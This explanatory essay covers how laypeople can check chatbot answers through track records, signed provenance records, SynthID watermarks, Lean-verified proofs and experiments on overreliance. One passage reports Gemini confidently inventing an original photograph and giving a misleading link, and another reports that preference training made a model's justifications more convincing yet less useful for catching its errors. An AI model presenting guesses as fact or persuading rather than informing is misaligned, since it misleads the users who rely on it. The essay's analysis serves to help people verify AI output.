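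Laypeople can check predictions about repairs sooner. They cannot judge "If you replace this valve, the boiler will start" before the repair, but ten minutes after it they can see whether the boiler starts. Goldman adds that many such questions have countless possible answers, so luck is a poor explanation for success. A person who guesses at yes/no questions gets five in a row right one time in 32. If each fault could lie in any of 50 parts, a guesser would get five in a row right about once in 300 million attempts.

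A layperson can build a record like this for a chatbot. She writes down its answers before she knows the outcomes, keeps the misses as well as the hits, and marks them herself. The record needs to be longer than most people would expect. A tool that is wrong 14% of the time still gets 20 questions in a row right about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on 20 questions can't rule out an error rate of 14%. A perfect score on 60 brings the limit down to about 5%, and 1% takes 300. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.)

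A long record can still mislead her about harder questions. The questions she can check today have answers that are easy to look up, which also makes them easy for a chatbot with web search. The chatbot could be wrong on 2% of the questions she can check and 20% of those she can't, and her record would show only the 2%. Questions that nobody could look up at the time are a fairer test, which is why the eclipse is a good example. But most of those questions are about forecasts or repairs, and a chatbot's good record on boiler repairs is only weak evidence that it is right about drug interactions.

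Updates are the other problem. Goldman allows a novice to extend some trust from a proven expert to the people that expert trained, since they probably learned the same methods. A new version of a chatbot is perhaps more like such a trainee than like the same expert a year older, and it can be worse than the version before it. GPT-5, for example, did worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where holiday photos were taken. Asking the new version the old questions again helps only partly, because it may have learned the outcomes in training.

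Fame is not a substitute for a track record of accuracy either. A Project Syndicate commentary on expert forecasters describes the hopeful view that competition weeds out pundits who are often wrong. Sceptics reply that the media also reward pundits for pleasing an audience, so famous pundits could even be less accurate than the rest. Both arguments seem to apply to popular chatbots.

### Signatures

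A camera or an editing program can attach a provenance record to a picture that lists the device or program used, the time and any edits. The most widely backed standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Anyone could type a false record, so the device or program signs it digitally.

To sign a picture, a device first computes a fingerprint of the file. This fingerprint is a number that changes completely if a single pixel does, unlike the fingerprints used in reverse image search, which hardly change when a picture is resized. The device then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, its private key, to create the signature. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

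RSA, one of the methods the standard allows, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the private key is 27, the public key is the pair 3 and 55, and the picture's fingerprint is 7. The signer multiplies 27 sevens together, divides by 55 and publishes the remainder, which is 28. The checker multiplies three 28s together, divides the result (21,952) by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody has altered the picture and its fingerprint is now 12, the check fails.

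A forger would need the 27, which anyone can work out once they have split 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that finding the prime factors of a number that large is hard, while checking them by multiplying is easy. But nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. In late November 2026, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a fast way to do it, which would have made RSA signatures forgeable. The company actually announced an attack on a little-used encryption method, and the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms.

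The arithmetic shows that whoever holds the private key signed this exact file. To learn who that is, the checker relies on a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches that the key belongs to, say, a certain camera maker. The user therefore has to trust the authority and assume that nobody has extracted the key from a camera. Even a valid signature from a genuine camera doesn't prove that the picture shows a real scene, because the camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made picture.

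According to SecurityBrief US, Google is adding a check of these records to the Gemini app, with Search and Chrome to follow. It will show whether a file is an unaltered camera original or someone has modified it, and with which tools. For the photo of the crates at the incinerator, the date alone would have shown that the picture was three years old, if the photographer's camera had signed it and every website since had kept the record. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, so most pictures that reach a phone probably have none.

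### Watermarks

SynthID, Google's watermark, is part of the content and so can survive a screenshot. For text, a program nudges the choice of words. In a simplified version, before each word, the program uses a secret key and the last few words to assign every possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by coin flip. It then draws two candidates according to the language model's usual probabilities and prefers one with a 1. Google's own method repeats this comparison over several rounds.

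In ordinary text, about half the words will have a 1. In marked text, the share is 75% if the two candidates always differ, and 62.5% if they are the same word half the time. At the lower share, a marked passage of 200 words would have about 125 ones, a number that unmarked text of that length reaches about three times in 10,000. A marked passage of 20 words would have about 12 or 13 ones, and unmarked text reaches 13 about 13% of the time. A short text therefore can't carry a reliable mark, and neither can one with little choice of words, such as a list of capital cities.

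Google's SynthID watermarks images using two neural networks trained together. One makes faint changes to the pixels, and the other learns to recover the pattern after cropping, compression or similar damage. MagicShot, which sells an AI video generator, lists three possible results in *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026*: present, absent or uncertain.

The watermark reader is thus a trained model, like the detectors in the previous section. But it looks for a deliberately planted pattern that has no reason to occur elsewhere, whereas those detectors rely on accidental traces. Suppose a mark consists of 64 digits, each 0 or 1, and the reader reports a match when at least 56 are right. If an unmarked photo yields random digits, it will pass about three times in ten billion. Real photos may not yield perfectly random digits, so developers still have to test their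 readers on many of them. The check is also independent in that a misleading caption that fools a chatbot doesn't change the pattern in the pixels.

In 2025 Google was testing a detection portal with journalists and media professionals. As of May 2026, it had chosen not to open a public one, according to ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search*. On 7 October 2026 it launched SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can upload an image or video. The site recognises only content made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, according to Novak's (2026) Gizmodo article *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*.

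Novak had Gemini make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot. He then uploaded it to the Gemini app, not to the new site. Gemini correctly replied that AI had generated or edited the image. It also described an original photograph without Grimace, supposedly taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Gizmodo could not find such a photo. When asked for the photo, Gemini gave a Facebook link that showed the two men shaking hands and led to a French article without the picture.

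The likely explanation is that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning", as Google writes in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The first part of the answer fits what a watermark reader can establish. The second part was the chatbot's guess, given in the same confident tone, so a user can't easily tell the two apart. A site that reports only whether it found the watermark is therefore safer.

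A watermark detector can mislead even when it correctly reports "present". Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes SynthID as a tool for identifying content that AI has generated or altered. If someone sharpens a real photo of a flood with Google's AI, the photo may carry the watermark even though the flood happened.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. When Novak uploaded a version of the golf picture made by Grok, the site found no watermark and reported that a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the image, but that another organisation's might have. That is a fair answer, but Novak expects many people to think it means a picture is real. Suppose that 30% of the pictures people doubt are AI-made and that half of those carry a readable mark. If a check finds no mark, the chance that a picture is AI-made falls from 30% to 18%. If only a tenth carry one,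 it falls to 28%. A tenth is probably closer than half for deliberate fakes, since someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

### Sums, code and quotations

People have always used many of the checks that need no AI. If a chatbot gives the monthly payment on a five-year loan of $12,000 at 6% a year as $231.99, a borrower can check it without knowing the formula. In a spreadsheet, she can add half a percent to the balance, subtract the payment, and repeat this 60 times. The balance ends within a dollar of zero, so the payment is right. She would still need to check whether her bank charges 6% or adds a fee.

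Running code is a similar test, though it covers only the cases somebody tries. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gives correct dates from 1901 to 2099 but fails in 2100, which is not a leap year. A user could test it on every birthday in her family and never find the mistake. If the chatbot also writes the tests, they may leave out the same case the program does.

A quotation is easier to check. The reader opens the named document and searches for eight or ten consecutive words from the quotation. An exact match is almost never accidental, so it shows that the document contains the sentence, though not that the sentence is true or that the next one doesn't retract it. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot may have invented the quotation, but a translation, a scanned page or a word split across two lines can also prevent a match. The reader can then try a shorter phrase.

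### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians and AI companies now use mechanical checks on arguments far too long for a layperson to follow. In the programming language Lean, a proof consists of steps so small that a program can test each one. Lean's core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how.

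Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to close. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean version of a simplified form of his proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the Lean proof's length as 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library it builds on.

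Nobody has to trust those agents, and the excerpts from their reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* give good reason not to. One agent based a plan on a false belief about the coefficients of certain functions, until another agent pointed out the mistake. Elsewhere Claude misremembered a number, noticed that it didn't fit a formula, and corrected itself. Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in these excerpts and didn't need to, because the kernel rejects any false step, even if a mistaken plan wastes an agent's time.

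This also changes what experts rely on. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding some famous results in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher whose own theorem an OpenAI model had improved on presumes the new proof is correct before digesting it, because there is supposedly a Lean version.

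The word "supposedly" matters because somebody has to have run the check. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can do so, and a rival company would have a reason to announce a failure. Few laypeople will recheck 13 million lines, but it is easier to trust that one of many competent strangers would have spoken up than to trust the company. A reader also needs to know whether the result in question has a Lean proof at all. Some of the hundreds of papers OpenAI released in October 2026 had one and others did not, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

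The checker can also have faults. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long and that Lean marked as correct. According to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), one of Lean's functions for cutting up text had a definition that made a certain slice empty, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

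The bug was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within days. A one-line command that lists everything a proof assumes would also have exposed the trick, because this proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiled code is right. Anthropic's proof of the same theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two separate checking programs accepted it.

### What the formal statement says

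The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the headline claim. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes this blind spot. A premise may be missing or a definition may have changed, so a person has to check. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) similarly says that a wrongly coded statement is more likely than a bug in Lean.

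Such a mistake is unlikely with Fermat's Last Theorem. Humans wrote the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement of the theorem already in Mathlib. The goal is one line long and involves only whole numbers, so a patient layperson could read it.

VP ≠ VNP needs much more explanation. In a two-by-two table of numbers with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger tables have longer versions of both. Despite the missing minus signs, the permanent seems far harder to compute, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can do it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that he was right, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's shows that for an $n \times n$ table the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

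$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $c(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually overtakes $k \log n$ however large $k$ is, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

To understand the formal statement, a reader has to know how it defines a sequence of operations and its size, among other things. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow specifies that a computation may reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition had accidentally forbidden this, the kernel would have accepted a true but weaker theorem. An expert can check a few pages of definitions far more quickly than a 70-page proof, and two companies presumably wrote their definitions separately. But a layperson still has to trust experts that the definitions are right.

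A theorem's name does not show what has been proved. Reservoir, a directory of Lean projects, lists one containing a theorem named for a result that would imply P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science. The theorem depends on an assumption that contradicts itself, and the project's own notes say it does not prove P ≠ NP.

Press reports accurately called VP ≠ VNP the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the P versus NP question was nearly solved. That question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's post explains that the new result does not settle it, because computers can do things that additions and multiplications of numbers may not capture. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade likewise expects that settling P versus NP will take new mathematical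 methods.

Smaller mismatches are common. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, its Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but Lean did not check the exact formula in the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result on the equations of fluid flow was narrower than the one it had announced.

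The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies these proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. He expects critics to cite small differences between the Lean and the prose as if they refuted the result, and he has no patience for them. He is right about the proofs, but a layperson who reads only "AI solves P versus NP" hasn't seen the proof and needs that sentence checked.

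### Forecasts, causes and advice

Different people can repeat the steps of these checks and get the same result, and a false claim is unlikely to pass, whatever caused the AI's error. In terms of Bayes' rule, passing has a large likelihood ratio, which doesn't shrink when two AI systems have read the same article. But these checks only work when the claim is exact. They need a particular file, sum, sentence or formal statement, and much of what people ask chatbots doesn't involve one.

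Laypeople can eventually check a forecast, but usually only after making the decision that depended on it. Many forecasts are also probabilities, which a single outcome can't refute. If a chatbot gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast may still have been sound. It takes around 80 days with a 70% forecast to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" comes true 70% of the time from one whose "70%" comes true only 60% of the time. Nobody makes enough career moves to test career forecasts this way.

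Claims about causes are harder to check, since they concern what would have happened otherwise. Goldman's novice sees that a treatment works when the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do. One successful repair is good evidence that advice about a boiler was right, because boilers don't mend themselves. But colds clear up without treatment, so someone who follows a chatbot's remedy and feels well by Friday has learned almost nothing about whether it works. She would need a comparison with many people who didn't take it, which means finding a study and trusting the people who ran it.

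Good advice depends partly on what the person wants. Suppose someone asks an AI whether to take a job in another city. She can check the figures in its advice, such as the rent, the salary after tax and the length of the commute, but a signature or a proof checker can't confirm how much an hour's commute matters to her. If she takes the job, later events won't show whether she should have, because she can't see how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

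## What people do with an AI's help in checking

Most questions that people bring to a chatbot can't be checked by looking up a batch number or redoing a sum. A layperson reads what an AI tells her about the claim and decides whether to believe it, so what matters is the accuracy of her judgment, which can be much lower than the AI's. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on this and describes one in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with leading chatbots. These participants identified the condition and the right course of action less often than the same models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual methods.

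### How a good helper can fail to help

Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and one person can easily do both.

Suppose a woman and her AI helper separately judge whether each of 100 claims is true. She gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 60, only she is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. After reading the AI's verdicts, she switches to the AI's answer on ten of the 30 claims where they differ. The AI was right on five of those and she was right on the other five, so her score is still 70. She would have scored 80 by always following the AI, and 90 by always knowing which of them to believe.

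She followed the AI in a third of their disagreements. Trusting it more could have brought her up to the AI's 80 at most. To do better than that, she has to tell its good advice from its bad advice, which is hard when she asked because she didn't know the answer.

Accepting a wrong verdict from the AI also doesn't prove that it misled anyone. On the ten claims where she and the AI are both wrong, she would have made the same mistake without its help. A fair test of overreliance therefore compares people who have the AI's help with people who don't, on the claims that the AI gets wrong.

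### Evidence without the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited people online, without selecting for fact-checking skill, to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI helper searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%.

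The study focused mainly on 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only about 60% of them, and people judging them without its help did better. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each judged these and other doubtful sentences with different parts of the AI's output on screen.

The group that saw only search results and selected quotations did best. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, its members judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, against 71.3% for people with no help. Where the hidden verdict was wrong they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, so the evidence did no measurable harm. That makes sense if the AI often found relevant quotations and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Overall accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for the group without help. (The split scores imply a slightly lower figure for the unaided group, about 67%.)

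People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored as high as 86% when the AI was right, better than with evidence alone. But they did so much worse when it was wrong that their overall accuracy was no better than the unaided group's. This implies that their score on the AI's mistakes fell from 61.5% to about 40%. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a one-round version of debate, in which people saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

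A checker should sometimes show its verdict. The published figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time on the sentences where it was confident, well above what people managed. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict on those sentences and leaving the doubtful ones to a majority vote of people who had the evidence. A layperson using a chatbot rarely sees a tested confidence score, so she doesn't know which kind of sentence she is looking at.

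### When an AI explains why the answer is right

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, also compared evidence with explanations in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Their 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third read an AI's explanation of the answer.

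| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who read explanations missed well over half of the wrong answers. Judged by the second row alone, the three formats would look about equally safe, because the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

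Overall accuracy hides this because accepting nearly every answer gives a fairly high score when most answers are right, and a higher one with a better AI. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored highest, with 95% of its judgments right against 90% for readers of the whole article, while still missing 60% of the errors.

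Irons and colleagues told participants in the explanation group that "a different AI" would check the answer, which is what someone who asks a second chatbot would expect. But the same model wrote the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to justify each answer, right or wrong. Some explanations argued against the wrong answers anyway. The result therefore applies mostly to questions like "why is this true?". Asking for the strongest reasons to doubt an answer may work better, but the researchers didn't test that.

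Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. The three groups were about equally accurate when the answer was a place name or a piece of equipment. The explanations made people less accurate on lists and summaries, which take longest to check. Three paragraphs can also leave out something a summary depends on, and the people with the whole article scored highest on these answers.

In another experiment, explanations did less harm. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. People could open two documents of evidence with one click. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and a control group got neither. Everyone then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

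Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Since half of the verdicts were wrong by design, about a third of those they used were wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to how often participants used right or wrong verdicts, but they made participants less likely to open every document. In the control group, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations.

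So people partly read the explanations instead of the evidence, with no detectable increase in errors. One likely reason is that the evidence was easy to reach. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, where people had to follow a link to another site to check, only 10% to 28% did. The task also differed from the CSIRO one in offering "do more research", which is an easy choice for someone who isn't sure.

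Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Many tried to guess the sources anyway. Some found a document more credible because it contained statistics, though they couldn't see where the statistics came from.

### What makes an explanation useful

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the Copenhagen experiment by Warren and colleagues. It distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps the reader do something, such as reject a wrong verdict. The thesis compares prose explanations with step-by-step reasoning and with highlights of the words that most influenced the model.

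A layperson who reads an explanation can judge only whether it is plausible. A less fluent explanation, such as highlighted words, might help her more. If a model accepted the heartburn story because an article contained "recall" and the name of the drug, highlighting only those words would show her that the model hadn't used any dates. But even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only how the model reached its answer, which may still be false.

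Usefulness is something researchers can measure, and Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for it. They first ask whether a reader judges an answer correctly without seeing the model's justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the reader accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that she rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). In each group they then measure how often a reader who does see the justification judges correctly, and they average the four results:

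$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}}{4}$$

Someone who accepts every answer scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5. Unlike overall accuracy, that average doesn't rise when the model makes fewer mistakes.

Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right in 127 of 152 judgments (83.6%) without a justification and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with one. The difference is too small to show that justifications hurt, but the experiment gives no sign that they helped.

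For the larger comparisons, the researchers used three small AI models as readers, whose judgments agreed moderately well with the students'. The most accurate of the seven models they compared tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because the AI readers had more trouble catching their wrong answers. Part of the reason could be that strong models make their mistakes on harder questions, and the four groups correct only roughly for difficulty. Training also seems to matter. When one small open model justified its answers, the AI readers caught 72% of the arithmetic errors they had missed without a justification. That share fell to 60% after the model's developers trained it further on which answers people prefer, as one would expect if this training rewards sounding convincing.

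Rewriting the justifications in another style didn't help, and neither did adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence. The two methods that worked both added new information. One compared a solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and the other used an outside fact-check.

### Wrong and uncertain fact-checks

When an AI answers that it isn't sure, people may take that as a verdict too. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and answered that it was unsure about the other 13.

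Among participants who had to say whether they believed the headlines, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT mislabelled fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points, though there were only two of these. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

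On this set, believing a headline more because ChatGPT was unsure about it was a sound inference, even though it looks like a mistake. Of the 15 headlines that got an "unsure", 13 were true. By Bayes' rule, an "unsure" multiplied the odds that a headline was true by 6.5. Participants couldn't have known this, and most chatbot users can't either, because the meaning of "I can't confirm that" depends on what the chatbot can usually confirm.

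Later results are better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each one with a chatbot, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began with a clear verdict. The researchers gave it a political slant by limiting it to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and telling it to reflect that outlook. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's slant was opposed to the user's politics. The slant mattered mainly for true headlines that favoured the side the user opposed. Trust in those headlines rose less when the chatbot also leaned toward that side.

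This agrees with the survey experiment in which fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity also made beliefs more accurate. The newer model is an obvious reason for the improvement, but He and colleagues' participants also had to hold a conversation that included sources, while those in the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment read a fixed text under each headline.

In the newer experiment, wrong and inconclusive answers still shifted people's trust. The gains seem to come from chatbots being right more often, and there is little sign that users have become better at noticing when chatbots are wrong.

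### Judging before looking

If people are poor at sorting good advice from bad, one option is to use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

People who see an AI's advice before answering can lose the information they would get from comparing separate answers. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes/no questions, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. If they answer separately, they agree on 62 questions out of 100, and the shared answer is right about 90% of the time. On the other 38, the AI is right only 63% of the time. By comparing answers, the person can tell which ones to rely on and which need more work.

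If she sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it, she "agrees" on all 100, and each answer is 80% likely to be right. Her answers no longer reflect her own knowledge, like those of the guru's follower in Goldman's argument, and nobody can tell from them what she would have said on her own.

The tie-breaker then improves the doubtful 38. With $p_H$ for the accuracy of each person and $p_A$ for the AI's, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

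$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the example, the terms are 0.56, 0.098, and 0.168, which add up to about 83%. This is better than either the person or the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments about skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and other cases. Nobody in those datasets had followed the procedure, so the researchers reconstructed its results by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

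The real tie-breakers did less well than the formula assumes. On average, the person and the AI disagreed on about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right on 21 of these and the person on 13. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% of the 21 cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the 13 where they were right, so they ended up right on 17 or 18 of the 34. Tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of the 21 cases and 47% of the 13, or about 21 in all. Always siding with the AI would also have got 21 right. On average, then, the procedure makes up for people's reluctance to take good advice but hardly improves on the AI alone. Results for individual datasets differ.

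The 47% is a sign that people and machines make some of the same errors. When the AI was wrong, a second person who had not seen its answer was still slightly more likely to repeat its mistake than to avoid it. The procedure was therefore about 12 points worse than advice on the cases the AI got wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The procedure also needs more human work, since a tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from the order of events. Both people must also know something about the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, and in three comparisons advice with an explanation did better than the procedure.

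A layperson on her own can still use the first half by writing down what she thinks, and why, before she asks a chatbot about the recall. She might write "probably not, because the pharmacy would have told me." If the chatbot disagrees, she knows to look for the notice or ask a pharmacist. A friend can also help settle the disagreement, as long as the friend doesn't just ask another chatbot. If she has no idea and only guesses, her agreement with the chatbot isn't evidence that it is right.

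### Practice with and without the answer

Judging first might also keep people in practice, which matters because the right kind of help depends on a person's skill. In a later round of the Google DeepMind study, people from the same pool, now more experienced, judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations that had helped earlier no longer made a difference on the doubtful sentences. The AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than having no help.

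Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people who discussed news headlines with a chatbot got better at judging headlines alone over a month, and found that they did not. The 67 participants judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, was instructed to persuade people of the right answer when they were wrong. Accuracy rose by 21% on average during the conversations, but by week four, accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

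The drop appeared in the tests straight after each conversation, mostly on fake items. The judgments people made before talking to the chatbot did not change significantly over the month. Each test had only four new items per person, so tiredness or a harder batch could have contributed. The experiment is better evidence that being told the answer teaches people little than that it makes them worse at judging items.

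### What makes people check at all

All of these experiments showed people the evidence or the AI's opinion, but at home people have to look for it themselves. Most people in the survey of checking habits said they do this. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people actually did. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, which was wrong half of the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

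Eighty-two people opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 were in between. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Many who think of themselves as selective checkers apparently check everything or nothing. Participants in the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment who could choose whether to see its fact-checks split similarly, with about half opening nearly all of them and the other half very few.

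People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open another site, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People also turned to ordinary websites more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. That suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject right ones.

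People who rated themselves as more familiar with a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers. One question was which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001. The chatbot answered elephants, and a 2006 study of Asian elephants is more famous than the dolphin study. Someone who vaguely remembers the elephant study will find the chatbot's answer reassuring.

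Half of the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. The warm tone didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. Its effect on accuracy was not significant, so the evidence that it does harm is still weak. Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained their choices, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

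Yazan and colleagues also report that consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy while visiting ordinary websites did not, and they suggest AI tools as an alternative way to check. However, in their own analysis, people who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more of them. The difference may therefore lie in the kind of person who consults several AI tools. The study was also an unusually hard test for web search, because the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results.

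Skipping a check can be perfectly reasonable. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being wrong, a check would expose the error with probability $d$, acting on the error would cost $L$, and checking costs $c$, then the check is worth making when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 60% of errors, a mistake that would waste half an hour justifies less than a minute of checking, which is why few people verify a café's opening hours. A mistake about the dose of a medicine justifies far more. People can usually estimate how much harm an error would do, and they know how long a check takes. They are worse at judging the chance that a given answer is wrong, since they were no more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones. It makes sense for them to decide when to check based more on the stakes and less on whether an answer sounds right.

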